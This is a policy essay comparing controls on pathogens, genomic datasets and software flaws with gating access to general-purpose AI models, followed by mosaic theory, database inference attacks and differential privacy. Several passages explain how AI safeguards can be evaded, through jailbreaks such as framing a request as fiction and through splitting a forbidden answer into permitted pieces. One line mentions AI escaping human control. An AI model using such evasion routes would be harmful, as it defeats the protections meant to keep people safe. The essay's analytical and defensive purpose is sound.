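# Why access controls for pathogens, datasets and exploit details transfer poorly to general-purpose AI

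## How gates on pathogens, datasets and exploit details work, and how people reach an AI model

Governments and institutions restrict access to some things because they could be used to do great harm. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can keep Ebola virus. Medical researchers who want the genomes of study volunteers apply to a committee. People who find a serious flaw in widely used software usually tell its maker privately and publish once a fix exists. Each of these arrangements is an access control, or gate, which lets only approved people or institutions obtain something dangerous and is backed by records and penalties. The restricted things are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, so an outright ban would prevent too much legitimate work.

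Many researchers and officials have proposed similar gates for capable AI models. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), for example, treats the American rules on pathogens as in some respects a good precedent for licensing AI developers. Most of the proposals concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of tasks across many fields. People disagree about how well such gates suit these models, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the older gates consist of and how people get access to a model.

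A working gate has five parts: a list of what it covers, a process for deciding who may have the listed items, a check on each transfer between holders, a record of what each holder has, and a set response when material goes missing or a holder breaks the rules. The response can range from an incident report to loss of access or prosecution. Without the list, nobody knows what to record, and without the records, a theft can go unnoticed.

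### Pathogens and toxins

The most elaborate of the three gates is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which has run since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service handles threats to livestock and crops. The latest annual report listed by CDC as of July 2026 covers 2024 (CDC, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*). At the end of that year, the program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

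The controls are based on a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, ranging from the smallpox virus and ricin to a bacterium that wilts plants. About half of the registered institutions (119) may hold Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. A scientist can ask the Program to exempt a weakened strain, as one did unsuccessfully in 2024 for a version of African swine fever virus. A few kinds of experiment also need separate permission, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control.

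A scientist needs two approvals to work with a listed agent. The first is for the institution, which files a form describing the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the work. Inspectors visit before the Program issues a certificate, which covers only the work described. The second is for the individual. A unit of the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the person, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful presence in the country and unlawful drug use. The clearance lasts three years. In 2024 the Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and denied 18 people. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. The check covers only existing records, so a person with a clean record passes regardless of intent.

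Approval can be slow. Only three institutions applied in 2024, and the Program was still processing twelve older applications. One of the seven applications it approved that year dated from 2019.

Every shipment needs prior authorization. The Program approved 231 in 2024, and institutions cancelled 47 of those before shipping. The recipient must be registered but the sender need not be, because unregistered laboratories sometimes find dangerous organisms unexpectedly, for example when a hospital laboratory tests a patient's sample and finds plague. The laboratory must then report the finding, and must register if it wants to keep the organism. Laboratories filed 1,484 such reports in 2024.

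Each institution keeps its own inventory, and the Program maintains a national database of institutions, their locations, their agents and the people with access. Laboratories also report what they are doing with their agents, and revisions to those reports made up 551 of the 960 registration changes that needed review in 2024.

The Federal Select Agent Program finds breaches through inspections, some of them unannounced, and through reports that institutions must file. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one per institution. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. The program can require a supervised plan of correction, suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a case for fines, and it notifies the FBI of possible security matters. In 2024 it notified the FBI 14 times and suspended no registrations.

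In the same year, institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. In one case the laboratory later found the material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. That is a good record, though it depends largely on what institutions notice and report. Enforcement has been harsher at times. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that by 2016 the Program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten institutions, out of roughly 300 then registered. They infer that risky conduct would be more common without the gate, which is plausible, although nobody can observe how the laboratories would have behaved without it.

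### Research data

The gate on sensitive research data mainly protects the people the data describe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds large studies of human genomes and holds the results in controlled-access repositories, whose catalogue of datasets is the list of controlled items. A researcher who wants a dataset files a data access request with one or two paragraphs on the planned work. An official of the researcher's university also signs the request, and an NIH Data Access Committee approves or rejects it. Only established investigators may apply in their own names, so students and postdoctoral fellows work under one.

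An approved researcher must follow a data use agreement, a contract that sets conditions on using the data. Under NIH's version, access lasts a year unless renewed. The researcher may use the data only for the project in the request, may not try to identify the volunteers, and may not pass the data, or anything derived from them, to anyone outside the approved group. A collaborator at another university has to file a separate request. NIH posts the investigator's name and statement of purpose on a public website. If data leak, the investigator must tell NIH within 24 hours and send a written account within three business days. NIH can then cut off access to all its controlled datasets at once.

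Like the pathogen regime, the dataset regime is small. For a paperwork review, NIH (2026) estimated that 1,123 investigators a year file four new requests each, or about 4,500 in total. Each request takes the investigator about 45 minutes and the signing official half an hour.

NIH's controls on datasets differ from the pathogen regime because researchers usually download a copy once the committee approves their request. From then on, NIH relies on the contract, the yearly progress report and the researcher's honesty about accidents. Withdrawing approval does not by itself erase a file from a university's server. Officials have been tightening the rules around these copies. NIH repositories had to meet further NIH security standards from February 2026, and the UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how publicly funded holders of genomes should decide on access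 requests, including those from abroad.

Some data holders let people analyse data without giving them a copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted research environments, in which approved users send their programs to the data. The programs run on locked-down computers that the data holder controls, and only results that have passed a check may leave. OpenSAFELY in England works this way for health records. This arrangement is less convenient for researchers and is still unproven for training large AI models, but it lets the holder keep an audit log of who did what with the data. The distinction between having a copy and using one that the holder controls also matters a great deal for AI models.

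### Software flaws

Coordinated disclosure means sharing a software flaw privately with those who can fix it before anyone publishes it. The gate restricts knowledge of where the flaw lies and how to exploit it. An attacker who learns this can use it against any machine that still runs the faulty program.

No government keeps a list of the software flaws this gate covers. A flaw comes under it when the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, and asks for secrecy. The finder and vendor then decide who else needs to know, usually based on who can help fix the flaw. If many products share the faulty component, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may step in. Before receiving the details, each additional person or organization accepts an embargo, a promise to keep them secret until an agreed date. The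 record of who has the details amounts to each party knowing whom it has told.

This gate is designed to expire. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, usually gives a vendor 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center usually allows 45. The finder then publishes whether or not the vendor is ready, because without a deadline some vendors would never fix the flaw. Publication also lets everyone else know that they need to install the fix.

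When details of a flaw leak early, nobody can make them secret again, so the people preparing the repair rush to release it. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors now known as Meltdown and Spectre. Chip makers, cloud companies and the developers of the main operating systems prepared repairs in secret and agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders guessed at the problem from odd changes to Linux, the press reported it, and the researchers published on 3 January. Penalties for leaking are mostly informal; a firm that leaks may not be warned about the next flaw. No register exists from which to count the people involved, but the group for any one flaw is small, often a few engineers.

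### Weights, served models and open-weight models

A current AI model starts as a program full of random numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the program does well on a very large set of examples. The file of learned numbers is called the weights, and anyone who has it can run the model.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) separates a model's weights from its code and training data because each gives its holder something different. The code alone describes the model's design. With the code and data, a competent person can rebuild the model if they can pay for the computing. With the code and weights, they have the finished model immediately. The paper covers specialized biology tools, but general-purpose models have the same components.

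Developers let people reach a model in two main ways. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Users can then adapt it, share it and remove its safeguards with nobody watching, and as Carter and Butchello point out, the developer will probably never be able to take it back. A served model runs on computers belonging to its owner or a partner. Users can only send it requests, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive answers but never the weights. Google DeepMind has used both routes for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Any user can query it on the company's servers, and people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

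A request to a served model goes through several steps on the owner's side. Suppose a man cleaning his bathroom asks a chatbot on his phone whether he can put bleach on tiles he has just treated with descaler. The provider's computers match the question to an account and check that he has not exceeded his allowance. A safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks, flags or reroutes risky requests or answers, may then read it. The question involves two products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, but it is plainly about safety, so the classifier lets it through. The large model then writes its reply a fragment at a time, telling him not to use bleach until he has rinsed the tiles well and opened a window. A classifier may also check the reply as it is being written. The text reaches the phone within seconds, and the provider typically keeps a record of the exchange for a while.

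If the man had asked how to fill a stairwell with the gas, the provider's system could have refused, passed the exchange to a human reviewer or sent the request to a more restricted model. The large model itself has usually been trained to decline such requests. These safeguards can fail, for instance through a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel. If the man ran an open-weight model on his own laptop, the model would keep any such training unless someone had removed it, but no provider could read the question, refuse it or close his account.

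Safeguards that stop a poisoner will sometimes also stop a toxicologist. The usual answer is vetted access, which providers also call trusted or managed access. The provider checks who a user is and then gives that user a model, or a version of it, with fewer restrictions. This is the closest AI equivalent to the second part of an older gate, the decision on who may have what. Carter and Butchello propose tiers of this kind for biological tools. Only tools in the lowest of their four risk levels would be open for anyone to download, and the checks on users would grow stricter with the risk. At a given level, the developer could apply looser checks to API users than to people who download the weights, because a developer who serves the tool can still monitor its use and keep the safeguards in place.

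Four differences and one advantage affect whether a gate can work as well for AI as it does for anthrax or an unpatched software flaw. First, a general-purpose model has no single dangerous subject, and it answers follow-up questions. Second, people can copy it without limit once its weights are released or leaked. Third, people can cause harm by combining answers that are harmless individually. Fourth, it has hundreds of millions of users. The advantage is that an owner who runs a model on its own computers can monitor, change or withdraw it, which nobody can do with a pathogen sample in someone else's freezer.

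## The argument from comparison: what a list can name and what it cannot

People who want to restrict AI most often compare it with nuclear weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with civil reactors are not diverting material to bombs. Nuclear controls are stricter than those on pathogens, genomes and software flaws, and have a longer record, so they help show what properties a thing must have for access controls to work on it.

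### Why nuclear controls follow the material

The United States at first tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission control of both and barred Americans from sharing information on industrial uses with other countries. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb three years later. In the mid-1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no weapons background designed a bomb using only public sources. The laboratory considered their design credible.

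*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, gives two reasons why secrecy could not be enough to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Nobody can take back a leaked secret, and a determined country can repeat the research without stealing anything. Governments still guard weapons designs, but they built non-proliferation around physical things they could watch: fissile material, test explosions and missiles. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, although dozens could have built or acquired them. Controls on material helped by giving inspectors something they could check, though alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries.

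Uranium suits access controls because it has few uses, its holders can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and a country with enough of the right kind has done most of the work of building a bomb. A general-purpose AI model differs on all four counts, to varying degrees.

### Scope, excludability, counting and possession

A physical step separates the two main uses of nuclear technology, power and weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has therefore been able to make agreements with nearly fifty countries that receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. The separation is less clear than Klyman and Piliero allow, because France extracts plutonium for use in its power stations, but an inspector can at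 least measure how enriched a batch of uranium is. AI has no equivalent step, because the same system that helps a chemist make a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why this breadth makes a regulator's job harder. A regulator can write discrimination rules to fit a program that only scores loan applicants. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, draft a contract and write a children's story, and each use raises a different concern (bias, a client's secrets, what suits a child). The only features that all the uses share are technical ones, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these features because they are easy to measure, but they are a poor guide to any particular harm, so Wang and colleagues would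 use them sparingly and regulate what people do with the model instead. That is sensible for lending or hiring, where an identifiable business uses the model and has to answer for it, but it does less to stop a burglar, who is already breaking the law.

Refusing access also does more harm when a technology has many uses. When the Select Agent Program turns down a request to work with plague, a few scientists lose a project. Someone who loses access to a general-purpose model loses help with translation, study and programming as well as any help with weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) emphasizes this point. It argues that AI may help a country build terrible weapons, but so may training more physicists, and nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. The comparison with physicists is weak, though, because a degree takes years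 of supervised study, while a model can help a stranger the same afternoon.

AI Frontiers' second objection is about excludability, the ability to keep something from some people while others have it. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Afina and Lewis (2023) make the same point in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They argue that no country can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas AI is software and may be impossible to contain.

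A company that serves a model through accounts can exclude anyone by closing their account, but that person may be able to download a similar model elsewhere. Details of software flaws are also easy to copy, but restrictions on them only have to hold until a fix is out. Nobody is going to issue a fix that makes a model's general abilities useless to criminals.

Counting is harder still. As Afina and Lewis note, the materials for a nuclear weapon give off distinctive, measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect tiny traces. They can also weigh a shipment at both ends to check whether any is missing. A laboratory counts its vials of a pathogen, but a thief could take a trace and grow a fresh culture elsewhere without changing the count. Someone who steals a model's weights makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

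A regulator would also have to decide which models to count. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even one old, crude weapon transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises by degrees, at least short of some future superintelligence. A model just below any threshold will therefore be nearly as useful to a criminal as one just above it, and today's threshold may look odd in a year.

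The last difference is the source of the harm. Former Select Agent inspectors told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that handling the listed organisms is dangerous in itself, which is why the rules apply from the research stage rather than only once there is a product. A careless technician with no bad intentions can start an outbreak. A weights file on a disk is not dangerous in that way, because someone has to run the model, and with an ordinary chatbot most of the danger depends on what that person asks and then does. This contrast weakens as models act more on their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat an AI system that escapes human control as a threat alongside hostile states and terrorists. A pathogen is a better comparison for such a system than for a chatbot.

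### The same request from two people

Suppose a virologist in Texas asks a colleague in Georgia for a culture of Ebola virus. Ebola is on the list, so the colleague can ship it only if the Texas laboratory has a registration that covers it. Nobody has to judge the virologist's intentions, because the name of the organism determines whether the rules apply. Almost nobody outside a registered laboratory has a good reason to want Ebola, so the rule rarely blocks a legitimate request.

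Suppose two people send an AI model the same file of code, and both ask it to find any flaw that lets someone in without a password and to show how the flaw works. One maintains the booking system for a chain of dental clinics. The other wants the clinics' patient records and has discovered that the booking system runs on open-source code, which anyone can read.

A list that restricts "finding security flaws" stops the maintainer of a program as well as the thief who wants to attack it, along with every company that checks its software before release. Narrowing the entry to "showing how a flaw works" still gets in the maintainer's way, because she uses a demonstration to confirm that the flaw is real, and often to persuade a busy colleague to fix it. Listing sensitive programs doesn't help, because she and the thief are asking about the same program. The provider can't sort the answers into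 safe and harmful ones either, because the same paragraph tells the maintainer which line to change and the thief which line to attack.

The other parts of the gate also fail to distinguish the thief from the maintainer. The thief can write a statement of purpose, like those genome researchers send to NIH, at least as well as the maintainer can. The provider's records would contain a code review for each of them. They differ in whether they are responsible for the clinics' computers and in what they do next, and neither fact appears in the request.

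A provider could seek such facts, for instance by asking the maintainer to prove that she works for the clinics. This is a real option, but the provider would have no list of controlled items to narrow down whom it must check. Because Ebola is on a list, checkers only need to vet the few people who want it, whereas a provider vetting people who ask for code review would have to check nearly everyone who writes software.

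Many requests are less evenly balanced than the code review. Few people with innocent motives ask for complete instructions for growing a named pathogen in bulk and spreading it, so a provider can reasonably put that request on a list. A closed list can therefore work for some answers even when it can't work for a whole model. The code review is hard to judge, but requests like it are common, and blocking them would make software less safe.

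### Where the list fails in biology

A closed list has gaps even for pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya approve of the Select Agent Program but think it handles uncertain and extreme risks badly. It covers organisms already known to be dangerous but mostly misses those that someone could engineer to be dangerous, which many specialists consider the worst biological threat. Even naming the organisms is difficult, because biologists disagree about where one microbial species ends and the next begins. By 2016, such doubts had led to the destruction of microbial collections in thirteen documented cases.

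In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether, instead of relying on the list, regulators could predict from an organism's genetic sequence how dangerous it would be and control it on that basis. The committee concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were decades away, and perhaps more than a century. The timescale may be wrong, since the committee was writing before today's AI tools for biology, but its reasoning has held up better. A sequence alone can't fully determine how dangerous an organism is, because that also depends on the people it infects, their surroundings and whether a treatment exists.

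Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the same problem in AI. New abilities can appear without warning as developers train larger models, so a regulator may not be able to judge in advance which models will be dangerous. The parallel is imperfect because a regulator can put thousands of test questions to a model once it exists, while nobody is allowed to test an engineered virus on people. But Wang and colleagues warn that test questions often bear little resemblance to what people use the models for, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

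Canada regulates pathogens by licensing activities as well as organisms. Any laboratory that works with human pathogens or toxins above a certain risk level needs a licence, and a research laboratory must also submit a plan for managing its risks, including those from experiments that could make an organism more dangerous. Canada still keeps a list of especially dangerous agents with stricter rules, but they account for only 0.2% of regulated laboratory work. The list covers only the obvious cases and the rest are left to human judgement, so the system needs officials who are good at judging.

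### The case for borrowing

Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar mixture for AI, combining fixed tests for known dangers with case-by-case assessment. They would require licences from the development stage onwards, but only for the riskiest models. Developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, so the tests would need to stay private or change often.

In this plan the AI company takes the place of the laboratory, and I think that is where the comparison with pathogens is soundest.

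Only a few companies train the largest models, and they have offices and staff that inspectors can visit. The Select Agent Program shows that a government can hire inspectors who understand a difficult field, although most AI specialists can earn far more in industry. A developer's licence makes the company answerable for its precautions, but the company still has to tell the dental clinics' maintainer from the thief.

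Hendrycks and colleagues borrow more directly from weapons control. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states, a narrower aim than preventing all misuse. One proposal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, so governments could license their sale and track where they go. They also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. If that holds, a group without chips can't build a leading model.

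This is a good reply to the claim that AI has no excludable input. Even Klyman and Piliero, who are sceptical of the nuclear comparison, accept that governments can control computing power to some extent. AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already moved many advanced chips to China, that other countries will learn to make them, and that better algorithms reduce the need for them. The correlation doesn't rule out the last point, since a later model may reach the same score with much less computing. Chips are best described as partly excludable. Controls on them could delay a hostile group that wants to train its own leading model, even if some chips got through. They would do nothing about the thief, who needs only an account or a model that someone else has already trained.

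For misuse of existing models, Hendrycks and colleagues look to companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders and refuse those that match known pathogens. The comparison works for requests that a provider can match against something, but a request for code review contains nothing to match. The remaining option is to check customers, as the hazardous materials trade does. Hendrycks and colleagues class validating customers' information as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one where each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

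### When each precedent would fit

Vermeer asks when AI would resemble each of four older technologies closely enough for that technology's controls to serve as a model. His answers are conditional because the term "AI" covers many systems with different risks.

| Older technology | When it would be a useful guide for AI | What its controls relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | AI poses serious and broad risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor | Fissile material, weapons tests, delivery systems |
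| The internet | AI development poses minimal risks | Standards that engineers agreed among themselves |
| Genetic engineering | AI is easy to develop but poses substantial risks | Agreement among scientists, with help from trusted institutions |
| Encryption | Mainly a warning, where AI is easy to develop but risky | Export limits on software, which motivated users got around |

More than one row can apply at once. Training a leading model takes enormous resources and large buildings full of chips, which fits the nuclear row fairly well. Running a released model takes far less and fits the genetic engineering row. A policy suited to the company that trains a model may therefore be useless against someone who downloads it.

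The controls in the genetic engineering row depended on a consensus that AI lacks. In the 1970s, biologists worried about the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms voluntarily stopped certain experiments until a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards in 1975. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause. The community was small and mostly agreed about the danger. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but developers ignored it, including many who had signed it. Vermeer thinks a serious accident might change this.

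### What a comparison can establish

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim argues that the differences between AI and biological threats matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack living bodies, which change slowly and which researchers have studied intensively, while AI could do harm through computers, courts, markets or infrastructure. He adds that biology has well-developed ways of limiting harm and mandatory standards for reporting and safe handling, while AI had little of either when he wrote. These last two differences are institutional, and governments can build institutions, so they are as much reasons to write rules for AI as reasons to doubt that pathogen rules would fit.

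A reader replied under the post that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are analogous overall, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point the comparison is used to make. Manheim had already written that the differences alone are not enough to reject similar methods. In the discussion, he accepted narrow comparisons, such as that AI can spread between countries as nuclear technology can, but he opposed the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

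Anyone can copy a weights file, which is a strong objection to a plan that depends on counting copies but no objection to inspecting the companies that train models. Afina and Lewis therefore go too far when they conclude from AI's intangible nature that IAEA-style verification would not work. Their argument applies to finished software and much less to data centres.

Critics of the nuclear comparison propose other comparisons, which need the same test. Afina and Lewis recommend the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, as does AI Frontiers. The agency approves a drug for a stated use, based on trials of that use, but a general-purpose model has no stated use, which also makes it hard to put on a list. Staged release and independent audits might still be worth copying from drug regulation, but the central approval decision would need a different basis.

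A precedent can show that a kind of access control is possible, as the Select Agent Program does by licensing research before anyone has a product to sell, with laboratories tolerating it. A precedent can also suggest where a new control is likely to fail, as the case of engineered pathogens does. But whether a control on AI is worth having depends on quantities that a precedent can't supply, such as how much a model adds to what a determined person could find in a library, or how many maintainers a provider would turn away for each thief it stopped.

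## Formal results: when permitted answers add up to a forbidden one

The thief and the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system each sent a single request, and the provider couldn't tell them apart. Over a long series of requests, a provider might correctly judge each one harmless and still supply all the parts of an answer it would have refused to give whole. American officials have argued about the same problem with government secrets since at least 1950, and computer scientists later proved theorems about it.

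### Open facts, secret compilations

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if they reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept the order, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*.

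Lawyers call the idea behind this rule the mosaic theory. In 1978 a US appeals court compared foreign intelligence work to building a mosaic, because analysts fit together thousands of innocuous pieces until they can see how the whole operates. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that information can be combined this way but notes that people usually use the theory to argue for secrecy. That argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be a piece of some picture. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that agencies were increasingly using the theory to refuse requests, and that it was vague enough to justify refusing a great deal.

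Judges seldom set a limit either, since in national security cases they usually accept any plausible explanation from the government. In 2017, a judge let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, on the ground that they could reveal something not evident from the documents in isolation.

Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, thought that classifying a compilation of unclassified facts was the wrong way to protect a secret. He was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee, where officials held to what they called the keystone principle, that nobody can divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts up a secret photograph like a jigsaw, at least one piece must be secret too, or an adversary can collect the pieces and assemble them. So when a compilation of open facts gives away a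 secret, somebody made a mistake earlier by leaving every fact open. Quist made an exception for compilers who add expert judgement, because their contribution may itself be secret.

He also argued that releasing any number of unclassified items does no damage, since each release does none by definition and zeros add up to zero. This is a bad argument because it assumes the point in dispute, that damage adds up item by item. The keystone principle doesn't depend on this argument and is sound advice for anyone who can reasonably withhold a piece.

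Deciding how much to withhold is hard. Quist mentions a puzzle in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499.

This problem reached the courts when a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation treated a single unit's rating as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set because it would show how ready the whole force was to fight. The trial judge ordered the release, remarking that different people could get round any rule on compilations by asking for one rating each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. In 1982 the appeals court sided with the Army. "Significant New Decisions", in the Justice Department's newsletter *FOIA Update*, summarized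 the ruling as holding that the government could protect a sensitive compilation even if its parts were not necessarily classified. By then the Army had already taken the keystone approach, rewriting its regulation to make each unit's rating confidential.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland wrote an article on how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, an American political magazine. The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find everything in the article. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that even public information could become secret once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it.

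In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted the order, which was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He relied on more than the compilation argument, because he found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in public sources. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and he took this as a sign that the information was harder to get than the magazine claimed. But he also said that a country needs a large, sophisticated industry and a corps of inventive scientists to build one, which is another possible explanation for the small number.

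Warren then turned to the parts that were public. Morland had needed to ask the right questions and to have enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Someone without that skill could have learned little from the same library. Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that it might let a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends.

The order against one compiler had little effect once others had the same material. Other newspapers published the information and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's reference page *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran the article in November.

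Warren treated the compiler's skill as what was scarce. A general-purpose model can supply much of that skill to people who lack it, by telling them which facts matter and what to ask next, but it can't supply the factories. How closely the 1979 article resembles a dangerous conversation with a chatbot therefore depends on how much of the task is knowledge and how much is action, and that varies a lot between building a hydrogen bomb and breaking into a clinic's computers.

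### Two totals and one salary

Suppose a company with 20 staff lets its managers query a payroll database for total pay but, to protect individuals, the database rejects any question about fewer than five people. A manager asks for the total pay of all 20 and gets 1,000,000. He then asks for the total pay of the 19 people other than the head of sales and gets 930,000. Both questions comply with the rule, but the difference between the answers is the head of sales' salary, 70,000.

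Neither answer was a mistake on its own. The total for all 20 people reveals very little about any one of them, and the total for the other 19 doesn't include her. But anyone who has both totals can subtract one from the other to find her value, so the combined risk isn't zero even though Quist gave each answer a zero.

The company could also reject questions that leave out fewer than five people, so that every permitted group has between 5 and 15 members. Suppose ten staff work in Bristol and the other ten, including the head of sales, work in Leeds. The manager asks for the total pay of the Bristol staff and gets 480,000. He then asks for the total pay of everyone who works in Bristol or is head of sales. The total for those eleven people is 550,000, so he again learns her salary, which is 70,000.

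*The Tracker* (Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, 1979) shows that this trick works on almost every database. It uses a tracker, which is a group of permitted size that the questioner adds to a group too small to ask about and then subtracts from the result. Finding one usually takes little effort, so a stricter limit on group size hinders honest managers more than it protects salaries.

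The company could instead make its answers slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, asked how wrong they would have to be. In their model a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, dᵢ, which is 1 or 0 (whether the person has ever had treatment for depression, for example). A question names a group q and asks how many of its members have a 1. The true answer is

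a(q) = the sum of dᵢ over everyone in q,

and the database gives an answer A(q) that may be wrong by up to E, so that |A(q) − a(q)| ≤ E.

Suppose first that somebody asks about every possible group and then writes down any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Dinur and Nissim proved that this list is wrong about at most 4E people. One of the groups asked about contains everyone whose true bit is 1 but who has a 0 on the list. The true count for that group is its full size and the count from the list is zero. Both counts lie within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, at most 2E people have a wrong 1. If the database holds 1,000 people and every answer is wrong by up to 20, the questioner is still right about at least 920 of them.

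Asking about every possible group in a database of 1,000 people is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The second half of the result shows that far fewer questions are enough when the errors are smaller. If E grows more slowly than the square root of n (written E = o(√n)), about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions and a feasible amount of computing can recover all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the bits. As a rough guide, a database of 10,000 people that answers questions without limit needs errors on the order of 100 to prevent this. Much smaller errors are enough if its owner strictly limits the number of questions.

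### A budget for leakage

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns that limit into a form of accounting. It applies to a procedure M that answers questions with some randomness added. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

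Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any given answer at most about 1.105 times as likely, so nobody learns much about that person from the answer. This holds even if the questioner already knows everyone else's record. An exact total for a 20-person payroll would not meet the definition, because someone who knew 19 of the salaries could subtract them to find the last one.

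The rules for adding up answers are called composition rules. By the basic rule, k answers at ε each cost at most kε in total, so 100 answers at 0.1 cost 10. By the advanced rule, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, the total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is, roughly, a small chance that the guarantee fails. With δ′ at one in a million, the two terms come to about 5.26 and 1.05, or 6.3 altogether.

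These figures are upper limits on leakage, but neither guarantees much privacy. With a total of 10, one person's record can make some set of answers 22,000 times as likely, and 6.3 still allows a factor of more than 500. A hundred answers that are each nearly harmless can together reveal someone's private information.

The owner can therefore set a budget. If the total must not exceed 1, the basic rule allows ten answers at 0.1, or a hundred at 0.01 with ten times as much noise in each. The owner stops answering when the budget runs out, so nobody has to decide whether a question looks innocent. The budget applies to the data rather than to each person asking, so two managers who pool their answers can't exceed it.

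This protection reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. In the 20-person company, if no salary exceeds 100,000, the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds noise of typically 1,000,000, as much as the entire payroll. The same noise would be negligible in the total for a country of 50 million workers. The US Census Bureau could use differential privacy for its 2020 census, but a small firm would do better to keep its payroll private.

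### From salaries to dangerous knowledge

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply this way of thinking to AI models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They compare chatbot filters with early attempts to protect privacy by deleting names from datasets. Those attempts failed because an unusual combination of ordinary details can identify a person, especially to someone with other sources of information.

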